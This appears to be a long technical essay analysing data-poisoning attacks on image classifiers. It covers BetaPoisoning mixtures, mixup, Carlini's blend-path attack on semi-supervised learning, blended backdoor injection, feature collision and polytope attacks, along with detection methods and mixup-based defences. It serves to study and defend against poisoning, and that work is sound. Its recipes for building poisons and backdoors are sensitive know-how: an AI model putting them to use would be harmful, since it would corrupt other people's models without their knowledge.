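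A negative weight turns a prototype into its photographic negative. With weights of 1.2 and −0.6, the second pixel turns black because x_2 is bright there. The third pixel is bright in both prototypes but ends up at 0.42 because the subtraction removes more than half of what x_1 contributes. An object from x_2 would appear dark wherever it was bright, and its light-to-dark edges would become dark-to-light.

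In colour images, clipping can also change the hue. If every prototype has the same orange-brown pixel, with red, green and blue values of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.3, and the weights add up to 1.8, the sum is 1.44, 0.90 and 0.54. Clipping lowers only the red value, to 1, so red and green are nearly equal and the pixel turns pale yellow. If the total weight were large enough, all three values would reach the limit and the pixel would be white.

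Clipping the poison's pixel values to the valid range can raise its density score but never lower it. Every pixel of a real image is already within that range, so moving an out-of-range value to the nearest limit brings the poison closer to every real image.

BetaPoisoning's overbright starting images should have the worst saturation. With 15 prototypes, the random weights add up to about 7.5, so a pixel comes out brighter than white, on average, if its class average is above 1/7.5, or 0.13. With 30 prototypes, the weights add up to about 15 and the threshold falls to 0.07. Few pixels are that dark on average across a class of photographs, so the first mixture of 30 frogs should be almost entirely white. MNIST digits saturate a little less, because most of each image is black and a pixel that is black in every prototype stays black. Their first mixture should be a thick white shape on a black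 background.

Clipping also helps explain why the search could stall at this point. A pixel whose sum is 4 stays white when a weight changes slightly, so it gives the program no information about which way to adjust that weight. The loop in Cinà's thesis is slightly different, because it clips the image once more after every change of weights, but it has the same problem.

### The density score's preference for blends

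Suppose the attacker didn't mix prototypes at all and instead adjusted every pixel freely to get the highest density score. The result would still be a mixture. The gradient of the score, which gives the direction in which it rises fastest, is

∇P(x) = (2/(nh)) Σ w_j (x_j − x), where w_j = exp(−‖x − x_j‖² / h)

and the sum runs over all n surrogate images x_j of the imitated class. At a peak the gradient is zero, which means that

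x = Σ w_j x_j / Σ w_j

Every w_j is positive, and dividing by their sum makes the weights add up to 1. So every peak of the score is a convex combination of real images, whatever the value of h, and none needs clipping. This result is standard in statistics. *Bandwidth selection for kernel estimation in mixed multi-dimensional spaces* (2007) writes the gradient equivalently as the density multiplied by the shift from x towards the local average. *A review of mean-shift algorithms for clustering* (2015) describes how to find peaks by repeatedly moving a point to this average, which gives closer data more weight. Moving the point this way raises the density.

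BetaPoisoning combines only k prototypes, so it can usually only approximate such a peak. Its search stops when changing any single weight no longer helps. If no pixel has been clipped, this happens where the gap between x and the weighted average is perpendicular to every prototype. Then x is closer to the weighted average than any other image the prototypes can form.

The total of the final weights shows whether such an image would be saturated. Assume that the weighted average equals the class average m, and that the prototypes' deviations are equally long and at right angles to one another and to m. The best weights are then equal, and their total is

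M / (M + V/k)

where M is the squared length of m and V is the squared length of a deviation. For CIFAR-10 photographs with a mid-grey average, M is 3,072 × 0.5², or 768. Yousefzadeh's average distance of 4,838 becomes about 19 on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes V about 19²/2, or 180. The total is then 0.99 for 30 prototypes and 0.90 for two.

A search that reaches the middle of the class should therefore produce a hazy image with little or no clipping, perhaps slightly too dark. Heavy saturation would suggest that the search stopped early. Haze and saturation have different causes, so a poison need not show both.

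### One photograph or many

The bandwidth, h, determines how many images contribute to the weighted average. *The K-Modes Algorithm for Clustering* (Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang, 2013) describes the two extremes. If the bandwidth is very wide, all the images count equally and the peak is their ordinary average. If it is very narrow, the nearest image outweighs all the others, and each peak nearly coincides with one real image. Favoring high-density points therefore doesn't necessarily favor blended images.

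BetaPoisoning sets the bandwidth h to the average distance between images. This bandwidth is narrow in effect because the score divides the squared distance by h. For two images a typical distance apart, the exponent is therefore minus that distance, and at distances of 10 or 20 the contribution is tiny. The effect also depends on the units, since if pixel values ran from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, the exponents would be 255 times larger and the effective bandwidth much narrower.

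Suppose an idealised class has n images, all at the same distance D from one another, so that h = D. A poison identical to one of them receives a contribution of 1 from that image and almost nothing from the rest, so its score is about 1/n. The class average has a squared distance of about D²/2 from every image, so its score is about exp(−D/2). The average therefore scores higher only if D is less than 2 ln n.

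For 500 digits at an assumed distance of 10, the average scores higher than a single digit (0.0067 against 0.0020). For 250 photographs at a distance of 19, the average scores much lower than a single photograph (0.000075 against 0.004). In that case, the highest-scoring image would be an unaltered photograph, which the search could reach by giving one prototype a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0.

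This result counts against the simple claim that BetaPoisoning blends images because blends are dense, but it is consistent with the poisons that Gulciftci and Gursoy observed. In the idealised class, the average is still a local peak whenever D is less than n, so every small step away from it lowers the score. A search that starts with substantial weights on all the prototypes could easily settle there and never reach the higher peaks at the individual photographs.

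The distances between real photographs also vary. A low-contrast picture lies closer to the class average than a vivid one. When h is 19, a photograph at distance 8 from the average has about 460 times the influence of one at the typical distance of 13.4. The densest region of the class may therefore be a blend dominated by a few low-contrast pictures, which would look even flatter than an equally weighted average.

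Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang warn that density estimates tend to be bumpy, especially for data with many dimensions, unless the bandwidth is unreasonably wide. The formula alone can't predict which bump a particular search will end on. Printing the final weights would show this and would take a single line of code.

### Sums that can look plausible

The argument that mixtures look unrealistic has limits, most obviously when one weight dominates. If one prototype has a weight of 0.9 and 14 others share the remaining 0.1, the mixture keeps 90% of the contrast. A black-to-white outline from one of the minor prototypes appears as a brightness step of less than 2 out of 255. The mixture would look like the main photograph with slightly lower contrast. However, contrast isn't a reliable guide to realism, because two equal weights keep 71% of it, far more than 15 equal weights do, yet produce the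 most visible ghosting.

Mixing near-duplicates also does little damage. If the correlation between any two prototypes' deviations is ρ, an equal mixture of k prototypes keeps a fraction √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k) of the contrast. Fifteen frames from the same second of video might have a ρ of 0.9, and their average would keep 95% of the contrast. BetaPoisoning draws its prototypes at random from the whole class, so it would get such similar images only if the surrogate data were full of duplicates.

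A weighted sum of images can be realistic if it combines enough of them. With 3,072 linearly independent photographs, unrestricted weights like BetaPoisoning's could reproduce any CIFAR-10 image exactly. With 30 prototypes, the attack has only 30 weights to adjust, which is far too few to produce a realistic new image of a frog. Using so few prototypes makes the attack fast but limits the images it can produce.

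Some real photographs are sums of images. Levin and Weiss give the example of tourists' pictures of the Mona Lisa, in which the protective glass superimposes a reflection of the opposite wall on the painting. These photographs differ from digital mixtures because glass adds light, whereas an attacker adds stored pixel values, and cameras don't store values in strict proportion to light. The difference may not matter much, since Levin and Weiss assume in their method that the stored values add up, and a standard correction for the camera's response had no significant effect on their results.

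Reflections can make a blend of two photographs plausible, but a real photograph is unlikely to show 15 superimposed frogs. Theis's definition of realism implies that what counts as suspicious also depends on the source of the images. X-rays always show overlapping bones and organs, so a faint extra outline would be less suspicious in an X-ray than in a holiday photograph.

Alignment is probably the most important exception for BetaPoisoning. The contrast calculation concerns deviations from the class average, but a mixture also contains the average itself, which can be a recognisable picture if the images in the class line up. In a class where each image shows a white stripe, 3 pixels wide, on black, the middle of the stripe stays white in the average if the stripe's position never varies by more than one pixel. If the stripe is equally likely to start at any of 12 neighbouring positions,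 the average is a wide band with a brightness of at most 3/12, or 0.25. Here averaging is blurring in the strict sense, because it spreads one shape over all the positions it might occupy.

Francis Galton's composite portraits from the 1870s are the classic example of good alignment. He superimposed photographs of different people's faces with the eyes lined up, so the noses and mouths roughly overlapped too. The composites look like slightly blurred portraits of a single person, with most of the ghosting around the hair and clothes.

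Averaging valid images can produce an invalid one even when they all show the same digit. Carreira-Perpiñán and Wang averaged seven images of a "1", each rotated to a different angle. The average combined all the orientations and was no longer a valid "1", although each of the seven images was. They also tried using a peak of the images' estimated density. When they made the bandwidth wide enough to leave only one peak, the result was little better than the average. With a narrower bandwidth the peaks were valid digits, but there were several of them, since each represented only the images closest to it.

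Most MNIST digits are upright, centred and similar in size, so the average "0" should be a thick, soft ring that anyone can read. A BetaPoisoning mixture of zeros should look much the same, which would make its label, another digit, plainly wrong. Frogs in CIFAR-10 face in different directions, differ in size and sit on different backgrounds, so their average should contain little more than a vague central patch. A person might find a mixture of 30 frogs obviously strange but be unable to tell that its label, "ship", was wrong.

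## Experiments with blends of two images

Researchers have studied blends of two images far more than BetaPoisoning's mixtures of 15 or 30. Blending two images at similar weights should also produce the most visible ghosting, so these experiments are a good test of how obviously unrealistic images affect a classifier. Such images can improve or corrupt the classifier, depending largely on their labels.

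### Mixup

Developers often blend training images on purpose. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, introduced a technique that trains a network on examples of the form

x = λx_1 + (1 − λ)x_2

y = λy_1 + (1 − λ)y_2

where x_1 and x_2 are random training images, y_1 and y_2 are their labels, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. Each label is a list with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class, so labels can be averaged just like pixels. A blend of 70% frog and 30% ship gets the label "0.7 frog, 0.3 ship". The program draws new pairs and a new λ at every step, so the network hardly ever sees an untouched photograph.

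The setting α controls how evenly the two images are blended. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues used α = 1, which makes every λ equally likely, so 80% of the blends contain at least a tenth of each image. For ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes, they used smaller values. At α = 0.2, about two thirds of the blends are at least 90% one photograph and should look fairly normal.

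Mixup lowered one network's error rate from 5.6% to 4.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 25.6% to 21.1% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. On ImageNet, another network's error fell from 23.6% to 22.1%.

Unrealistic images can help because ordinary training constrains the network's output only at the training images. A large network can memorise those outputs and behave erratically on other inputs. Mixup also trains the network on blends of those images, so that its confidence shifts from one class to the other in proportion to the blend. *On Mixup Regularization* (2020) shows that this is equivalent to transforming each training example and then adding random perturbations that average to zero. Averaged over all possible partners x_2, the blend is λx_1 + (1 − λ)m, where m is the average of the whole training set. The network therefore trains on a faded copy of x_1 plus noise that looks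 like a faint second photograph.

Blended images don't have to look real for a network to learn from them. Zhang and colleagues report that a network trained only on equal averages of pairs of CIFAR-10 images still classified the real training images with very few errors. On ImageNet, though, errors on the real training images rose significantly.

In one comparison on CIFAR-10, blending images without also blending their labels made practically no difference to the error. Zhang and colleagues gave each blend the full label of whichever image had more weight. The error was 5.17%, compared with 5.18% for no blending and 4.24% for mixup, which blends the labels too. Each figure is from the better of two training settings.

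Even with honest labels, mixup can change what a classifier learns. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) proves that mixup still fits the original data under mild conditions, but gives an example where it doesn't. *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning* (2026) gives a very small example where the solution shifts. A quarter of the examples at input −1 are positive, as are three quarters of those at input 1. Logistic regression matches both frequencies and joins them with an S-shaped curve. Mixup's blended labels lie on a straight line between the two frequencies, which the curve can't follow exactly, so the best fit changes. The shift should be small, because the original curve gives 0.634 at input 0.5 and the line gives 0.625.

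Mixup blends only two images because Zhang and colleagues found no further benefit from three or more, whereas BetaPoisoning blends many, with unrestricted weights. The more important difference is that BetaPoisoning, unlike mixup, assigns false labels.

### What people see in a blend

*ARMOR* (2025), a paper on protecting images from unauthorised training, describes a later technique, PuzzleMix, as a remedy for mixup's unnatural-looking samples. To study how people perceive blended images, Collins, Bhatt and colleagues (2022), in *Human-in-the-Loop Mixup*, showed 81 people a total of 2,070 blends of two CIFAR-10 images, told them which two classes each blend combined, and asked them to estimate the proportions.

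The median estimates followed an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Participants were least sure about equal blends, with an average confidence of 0.63, compared with 0.79 when one image had 90% of the weight. But for one equal blend of a bird and a cat, the average estimate was 99% bird. In a follow-up where eight people could name any class, some saw classes that weren't in the blend.

The participants knew they were looking at blends, so the study doesn't measure whether people would notice one in a dataset. It does suggest that people would often struggle to decide how to label a blend, even if it looked odd to them.

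### A path of blends through unlabelled data

An attacker can also use unlabelled blends. Semi-supervised learning trains a classifier on a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. The classifier predicts labels for the unlabelled images, then trains on its confident predictions. FixMatch, one such method, reaches about 5% error on CIFAR-10. Experiments of this kind typically keep the labels of only 40 or 250 of the 50,000 images.

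In *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning*, Nicholas Carlini exploits this guessing to attack the classifier. For example, an attacker might want the classifier to label one particular image of a plane as a bird.

1. The attacker picks a source, an image of a bird that is in the labelled data.
2. The attacker makes a series of blends, (1 − t) × source + t × target, with t going from 0 (the bird) to 1 (the plane).
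3. The attacker adds the whole series to the unlabelled data.

The classifier soon learns the source image, because its label is known. The next blend is nearly identical, so the classifier confidently predicts "bird" for it too and starts training on that prediction. This makes "bird" the likely prediction for the following blend, and the process repeats until the classifier labels the plane image "bird" as well. A single blend isn't enough, because the classifier would give it the label of its natural neighbours.

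Carlini checked this explanation by saving the classifier's predictions after every epoch (one pass through the training data). In the run he plots, the classifier gave the source a bird-like "desired" label after about ten epochs. The label then spread along the path in order and reached the target at epoch 80.

The attack on FixMatch succeeded in 7 of 8 trials on CIFAR-10 when poisons made up 0.1% of the unlabelled data, or about 50 images, and in all eight trials at 0.2%. With so few trials, 7 of 8 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 47% to nearly 100%. In a larger experiment, the attack succeeded for 51% of 1,600 source and target pairs, but Carlini had cut the training short to save time. The rate varied by class, from 85% for labels such as "bird" to 25% for "horse".

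The attack succeeded 67% of the time when 0.1% of the unlabelled data was poisoned, and 91% of the time when 0.5% was, across three datasets and three modern training methods. It rarely worked on older, less accurate methods. Carlini suspects that better methods learn more from unlabelled data, including the poisons.

Both images should be visible in most of these poisons. Carlini's best results came from placing the blends somewhat more densely near the source, which implies that about 40 of 50 poisons contain at least a tenth of each image and about 25 contain at least a quarter of each. Carlini writes that a person inspecting linear blends could identify them as "out-of-distribution", meaning unlike the images the dataset is supposed to contain. He didn't test this on anyone, but his reasoning is sensible, since even a person without the medical training to label a scan could discard a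 picture that clearly isn't one.

When the attacker didn't know any labelled image and had to start from an unlabelled one, the plain version of the attack usually gave the images at both ends of the path a label that belonged to neither. Carlini found that the classifier had, by chance, confidently labelled a blend in the middle as another class, and that this label had spread in both directions. Some participants in the study by Collins and colleagues made a similar mistake.

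### The same attack without pixel blending

To make less suspicious poisons, Carlini used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to turn lists of numbers, called latent codes, into realistic images. He found codes that approximately reproduced the source and the target, blended the codes instead of the pixels, and generated an image from each blended code. With a GAN trained on faces, the images generated between a left-facing and a right-facing portrait would show the head turning, whereas pixel blending would show two overlapping heads.

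This version succeeded in 9 of 10 trials with poisons making up 1% of the unlabelled data. That is good evidence that the attack needs a smooth path between two images but not pixel blending or ghosting. It doesn't establish that the two versions are equally efficient, because this one used ten times as many poisons as the other did when it succeeded in 7 of 8 trials.

The path still included a short pixel blend at each end, because a GAN can rarely reproduce a given photograph exactly. Carlini used these blends to join the real source and target to their generated copies. He didn't measure how realistic the generated images looked.

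### Finding the path

Pixel blends are easy for a program to find because, if each image is treated as a point, all the blends of two images lie on a straight line. If u, v and w are three of them, then v − u is a multiple of w − u. Three real photographs essentially never lie on one line. Rounding to whole pixel values moves a CIFAR-10 blend only about 16 units off its line, while two training images are typically 4,838 units apart.

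Carlini found his poisons by trial and error in under ten minutes on a graphics processor. A program doesn't need to check all of the roughly 21 trillion possible triples of images in CIFAR-10. With 50 poisons among 50,000 images, about one random pair in a million consists of two poisons, and the line through those two passes through all the other poisons.

The line test fails for latent-space paths because a GAN isn't linear. The image it generates from the midpoint of two codes isn't the average of the images from those codes, so the path curves through pixel space. Only the short pixel blends at the ends of the path could still be straight.

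Clipping would weaken the test, but the test would still work. Clipping would move a blend off the line only at the pixels that the weights had pushed out of range. A program could ignore every pixel that is fully black or fully white and test the rest. Weights that don't add up to 1 would spread the mixtures of two images over a plane, so the program would have to test for planes instead of lines.

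Using many prototypes is a bigger obstacle to finding exact linear relations. A mixture of 15 images is exactly linearly related to them, but the defender may not have those images, and Cinà and colleagues draw a new set of prototypes for every poison. All the frog poisons are still combinations of the same 250 or so surrogate frogs, so any 251 poisons would be linearly related if none had been clipped. But the timing experiments used only 75 poisons, so a defender looking for exact relations among them would probably find none, even though the poisons bunch together.

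Carlini's second method starts with each image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two closest groups until the remaining ones are far apart. The poisons end up together in the largest group, and deleting that group stops the attack. This works because fifty blends divide the typical distance between two photographs into steps of about 100, while the closest two real photographs are 701 apart. However, the method depends on pixel distance being meaningful, and Carlini notes that it isn't for images that differ by a small shift or a change of colour.

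His third method uses the classifier's predictions during training instead of the images' pixels. Because the label spreads from one poison to the next along the path, a change in the prediction for one poison tends to show up in its neighbour an epoch later. For each pair of images, the program adds up the squared differences between the first image's changes and the second image's changes one epoch later. A small total suggests that the first image influenced the second. For each image, the program then averages the totals for the five images that seem to influence it most.

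In one typical run, this average was about 0.02 for clean images and below 0.0002 for every poison. The two groups did not overlap in any task where the attack had worked. Where it had failed, the method still found all the poisons but also flagged 0.1% of the clean images. The clean images closest to being flagged were near-duplicates of one another, so a dataset would lose little without them.

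The method requires training the classifier twice, and Carlini expects future attacks to evade it. It should also work on latent-space paths, since it doesn't depend on how the images look.

### A faint pattern over every poison

In blended injection, a backdoor attack, one of the two images is the same in every poison. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, attacked a face-recognition network by laying a fixed pattern over photographs of various people:

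poison = a × pattern + (1 − a) × photograph

Chen and colleagues tried two patterns, a picture of Hello Kitty and an image of random pixels. Their training data contained about 600,000 photographs of 1,283 people. The opacity a of the pattern is a number between 0 and 1. All the poisons are labeled with one person's name, and the trained network should then give that name to anyone whose photograph has the pattern on it.

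The table gives the success rates with 115 poisons.

| Pattern | Opacity in the poisons | Success at test opacity 0.1 | At 0.2 | At 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hello Kitty | 0.02 | 37.26% | 83.00% | not reported |
| Hello Kitty | 0.05 | 24.20% | 75.44% | not reported |
| Random pixels | 0.1 | 3.38% | 38.48% | 68.88% |
| Random pixels | 0.2 | 1.83% | 53.74% | 97.43% |

A more opaque pattern is easier to see, but using one at test time makes the attack much stronger. The pattern's opacity in the poisons has a less consistent effect. The Hello Kitty pattern worked slightly better at an opacity of 0.02 than at 0.05 with 115 poisons, but slightly worse with 230. The random pattern needed an opacity of 0.2 in the poisons to get above 97%, but this opacity made it less effective when the test pattern was very faint.

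Visibility also depends on the pattern. At an opacity of 0.2, Chen and colleagues could clearly see Hello Kitty as a watermark but found the random pattern hard to notice. This is expected, because a black-to-white outline at that opacity still makes a step of 51 out of 255 in pixel value, whereas random pixels have no outlines and look like grain. At 0.02, even Hello Kitty changes no pixel by more than about 5.

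A poison made by blending two images can work and still look almost exactly like a photograph. Blended injection can weight one image much more heavily than the other because the network only has to learn the pattern. BetaPoisoning has to place its poisons near the middle of a class, and a blend dominated by one photograph usually isn't there.

Chen and colleagues also tried removing the 5% of training images furthest from the average image. This caught none of the poisons from two of their other attacks, and they didn't report a test on full-image blending. It would probably do badly there too, since blending tends to move an image closer to the average.

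Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) view blended injection less favorably in *DeepPoison*. They used it as a baseline, with a large watermark in the middle of each face, and judged the watermarks "relatively obvious". A clustering program also detected the poisoned images easily, because the shared watermark gave them similar features. Neither paper based its judgment of visibility on a test with independent observers.

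### Mixing as a defence

Mixing can also make poisons less effective. Zhang and colleagues gave half of the CIFAR-10 training images random labels. A normally trained network ended with an error of 44.6%, compared with 12.7% for one trained with mixup. A network has more difficulty memorising a wrong label when the image never appears twice in the same form.

Borgnia, Geiping and colleagues (2021) tested the idea on deliberate attacks in *DP-InstaHide*. They expected blending a poison with other images, most of them clean, to dilute it. They also tested CutMix, which pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and blends the labels according to area. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10.

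| Attack | No defence | Mixup | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Convex polytope, which surrounds the target image with poisons in the network's representation | 95% | 70% | 50% |
| Backdoor patch on 10% of one class | 45.6% | 23.9% | 7.0% |
| Backdoor patch on all of one class | 98.3% | 99.8% | 14.1% |

The last row shows that dilution by mixup fails when every image of a class has the patch. Every blend that includes the class then has the patch too, so the patch remains a perfectly reliable clue. CutMix often pastes in a piece of an image from the class without the patch, so the network has to learn what the class itself looks like.

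Mixing more images helped against gradient matching, an attack that subtly alters 1% of the training images so that training on them moves the network's parameters in the direction the attacker wants. The attack succeeded in 45% of trials against blends of two images and 5% against blends of four. When the attacker prepared for the defence, these figures rose to 73% and 55%.

Borgnia and colleagues also prove a guarantee based on differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the result, so a few poisons can't change it much either. They show that adding random noise to equal blends of k images gives a guarantee at least k times as strong as adding the same noise to unmixed images, because each image makes up only 1/k of a blend. In practice, the defence usually did better than this worst-case guarantee.

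Mixup is still used as a defence. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, lists it and CutMix among the methods that dilute backdoor triggers. In *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) use mixup to protect semi-supervised learning from backdoors in the unlabelled data. They blend each suspect image with a clean labelled one, which always gets at least half the weight. The trigger stays visible, but it appears with labels from every class, so the network is less likely to link it to any one of them.

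Wang and colleagues' full method cut the average success rate of attacks from 84.7% to 1.8%, but mixup contributed only a little to that drop. The other two parts, which blur the images and train the network on which classes an image does not belong to, had already brought the rate down from about 90% to 1%. The researchers added mixup mainly to recover the accuracy lost by using those two parts.

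None of these papers tests mixup against BetaPoisoning, but mixup would probably do little to stop it. Dilution works when poisons are rare. If they make up 1% of the data, only about 4% of four-image blends contain one, and it is nearly always blended with three clean images. At the 20% used in BetaPoisoning's timing experiments, 59% of the blends would contain at least one poison. Mixup also helps a linear classifier less, because the classifier's score already changes linearly between any two images.

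## Experiments with attacks that do not mix pixels

If mixing pixels causes the haze and ghosting, poisons made without mixing should show neither. Feature collision is a good test because its inventors published one version without pixel mixing and one with it.

### Colliding with the target image

Before a neural network picks a class, it turns the image into a list of numbers, its features. Two images can look quite different and still have nearly the same features. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, exploit this by searching for the image x that minimises

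‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + μ‖x − b‖²

where f(x) is the list of features of x, t is the target image, b is the base image, and μ is a positive number. The first term is small when the poison's features are close to the target's. The second term is a penalty that grows as the poison's pixels move away from the base image, and μ sets how heavily it counts.

Suppose an attacker wants a network to classify one photograph of a fish as a dog. The attacker makes the poison by altering a base image, a photograph of a dog. The poison still looks like that dog, so anyone would label it "dog", but its features are nearly the same as the fish's. A network that learns to classify the poison as a dog is therefore likely to classify the fish as a dog too.

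The search for the poison has three steps:

1. The program starts with an exact copy of the base image.
2. It changes the pixels slightly in the direction that brings the features closest to the target's.
3. It replaces the result with a weighted average of that result and the base image, then returns to step 2.

Step 3 does technically mix pixels, because it takes a weighted average of two images. It causes no ghosting because the two images are nearly identical and their outlines line up. The fish contributes only its features, so none of its pixels enter the average.

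Staying close to the base image also preserves its edges. If no pixel value changes by more than 2 out of 255, the difference between two neighbouring pixels changes by at most 4. A black-to-white outline keeps at least 251 of its 255 levels of contrast, and any new edge has at most 4. The image therefore still shows an intact dog, and its label is still correct.

Shafahi and colleagues first tested the attack on transfer learning, in which developers take a network that someone else has trained and retrain only its last layer for a new task. They retrained the last layer of InceptionV3 on 900 dog images, 900 fish images and one poison. They did this 1,099 times, with a different test image as the target each time, and the attack always succeeded. Accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The success rate was still 100% when they replaced the penalty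 with a strict limit of 2 out of 255 on the change to each pixel value.

This was an easy case for the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights and was trained on only 1,801 images, so it could fit any labelling, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues note that 100% success isn't generally possible in transfer learning. They also judged the poisons visually indistinguishable from the base image, which is easy to believe given a change of 2 out of 255.

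### The overlay brings ghosting back

The attack is much harder when the victim retrains the whole network. Shafahi and colleagues tried a single poison image on a small network trained on CIFAR-10, with a plane as the target and a frog as the base image. The poison's features matched the plane's at first, but retraining changed the network's early layers and moved the poison's features back among those of the other frogs, while the target's features stayed among those of the other planes. The match had relied on flaws in how the network computed its features, and training on the poison corrected them.

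To stop the network from separating the poison from the target, Shafahi and colleagues put part of the target into the picture. They replaced each base image with

a × target + (1 − a) × base

where a is the opacity of the target, usually 0.3, and then ran the feature-collision search from there. They also used many poisons, each made from a different base image. With 50 poisons, about 0.1% of the training set, a bird was classified as a dog in about 60% of 30 trials. That is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 41% to 77%.

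In the plotted examples, the attack failed without any one of the pixel overlay, the feature-collision search or the variety of base images. So the attack needed the overlay, but the overlay alone wasn't enough.

Apart from the small changes made by the search, such a poison is a blend of the target image and the base image, with weights of 0.3 and 0.7. The target's outlines can appear as steps of up to 76 out of 255 in pixel value, and the base image's own outlines lose 30% of their strength. Feature collision without the overlay can leave every pixel within 2 levels of a real photograph, so almost all of the visible distortion comes from the mixing.

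Shafahi and colleagues published many of these poisons. They found that a 30% overlay was often hard to recognise in CIFAR-10's tiny images, while a 50% overlay was noticeable. Birds laid over dogs looked better than planes laid over frogs, which they admit "do not always look clean". Planes often appear against a plain sky, which may make their outlines easier to pick out as a separate layer.

They argue that a person checking labels probably wouldn't flag the poisons if that person doesn't know the target and doesn't see all the poisons side by side. They didn't test this on anyone. The second condition matters because the same faint copy of the target appears in the same place in every poison. If someone averaged all 50, the target would keep its 30% strength, while details unique to each base image would fade to about 10%.

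### When a penalty is too weak

Feature collision may not produce a clean image even without an overlay. It penalizes large changes but sets no hard limit on them, so the search may keep a large change that brings the image's features much closer to the target's.

In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (2020), Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues rebuilt several attacks and found that some poisons described as clean were visibly distorted. In one example, feature collision turned a clear photograph of a cat into an unrecognisable image. An attack can therefore distort an image without blending it with another photograph.

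### Averaging features instead of pixels

A poison that collides with the target in one network often fails to collide with it in another, which computes different features. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's network can search for a poison that collides with the target in many networks at once, but this search is much harder because each network may have hundreds or thousands of features to match.

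Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, tried to make networks classify a fish as a hook by altering photographs of hooks. The feature-collision search left the fish's tail visible in one poisoned photograph and almost a whole fish in another, although they had not programmed it to mix pixels. Reproducing the fish was apparently the easiest way to match so many features.

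Their alternative, Convex Polytope, relaxes the requirement. No single poison has to match the target, as long as a weighted average of all the poisons' features does. For one network, the attack minimises

‖f(t) − Σ c_j f(x_j)‖² / ‖f(t)‖²

where x_1, ..., x_k are the poisons, and the weights c_j are non-negative and add up to 1. The search adjusts both the poisons and the weights. Every pixel value of x_j must stay within 0.1 of its value in that poison's own base image, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the main experiments there were five poisons, and the program added this quantity up over 18 networks. Dividing by ‖f(t)‖² keeps networks with large feature values from dominating the total.

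Zhu and colleagues prove that, against a linear last layer, the attacker needs the target's features to be a convex combination of the poisons' features. Every linear classifier that puts all the poisons in one class then also puts the target there. If the features don't meet this condition, some linear classifier can separate the target from the poisons.

BetaPoisoning also uses an average, but its average is a new image that the attacker adds to the training set under a wrong label. In Convex Polytope, the average is only a list of features that matches the features of the target. The target is an ordinary photograph that the attacker neither alters nor adds to the training set.

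Averaging features is different from averaging pixels because networks aren't linear. Suppose a network has one feature, the square of an image's only pixel. Two poisons with pixel values of 0.2 and 0.8 have features of 0.04 and 0.64, which average 0.34. An image with that feature has a pixel value of about 0.58, while the average of the two pixels is 0.5. More importantly, Convex Polytope never averages pixels, so no step blends two ships into one hazy ship.

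The published examples mostly support this. The hook images made by Convex Polytope show no obvious trace of the fish, and its CIFAR-10 ships contain less of the target frogs than feature-collision ships do. But the comparison may not be entirely fair. According to Schwarzschild and colleagues, Zhu and colleagues limited the pixel changes in Convex Polytope but only penalized them in feature collision. That difference could partly explain the ghostly fish in the feature-collision images.

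A limit of 0.1 alone doesn't rule out ghosting, because laying the whole target over another image at 10% opacity never changes a pixel value by more than 0.1. The relaxed condition on the features probably matters too, because the search can satisfy it in many other ways.

### Equal weights without haze

*Bullseye Polytope* (Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues, 2020) makes a small change to Convex Polytope that provides an even better test of what causes the haze. Convex Polytope stops improving once the target's features are just inside the region that the poisons surround, so the target can easily fall outside it on the victim's slightly different network. *Bullseye Polytope* therefore fixes all the weights at 1/k, which pulls the target towards the centre of the region.

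With five poisons, each weight is 1/5. Averaging the pixels of five random ships with these weights would keep only 45% of the contrast that distinguishes one photograph from another, and each ship's outline would fade to a fifth of its strength. Bullseye Polytope applies the weights to the poisons' features instead of their pixels, so each poison still shows one recognisable ship in its original position.

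The new weights also made the attack more successful. When the victim retrained only the last layer, the version of Bullseye Polytope that also averages several randomised passes through each network succeeded 7.44 percentage points more often than Convex Polytope, averaged over the victim networks and the course of the search. The basic version took 47 minutes per target, compared with 1,002 for Convex Polytope, because it did not have to search for the weights.

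Aghakhani and colleagues report that Bullseye Polytope adds "noticeable amounts of noise". They tested how much of this noise the attack needs by varying the limit on pixel changes. The table shows the success rates with five poisons at each limit. The third column, calculated from the limit, gives the strongest false edge that could appear between two neighbouring pixels of equal brightness if one became brighter and the other darker by the full amount.

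| Limit (0 to 1 scale) | Limit (out of 255) | Strongest false edge (out of 255) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.6 | 5 | 4.5% |
| 0.03 | 7.7 | 15 | 33.0% |
| 0.05 | 12.8 | 26 | 40.4% |
| 0.1 | 25.5 | 51 | 42.5% |
| 0.2 | 51 | 102 | 39.8% |
| 0.3 | 76.5 | 153 | 43.3% |

Raising the distortion limit above 0.05 hardly helps the attack. The poisons' features no longer get closer to the target's, and the remaining failures mostly happen because genuine images of the target's class are too close to the target. Aghakhani and colleagues judged the poisons to look much less distorted at 0.03, where the attack is still more than three quarters as successful as it is at 0.1.

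In BetaPoisoning, by contrast, damage and unnatural appearance are harder to separate, because adding prototypes tends to increase both.

### What a pixel limit measures

Schwarzschild and colleagues show an image of a plane that Convex Polytope made extremely noisy with a limit of 25.5 out of 255. Such noise is easiest to see in smooth areas, such as sky, where there is no texture to hide a false edge of up to 51. The same change might go unnoticed in grass or gravel. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a limit of 8 in their own tests, which restricts false edges to 16, and every attack they had rebuilt became less effective.

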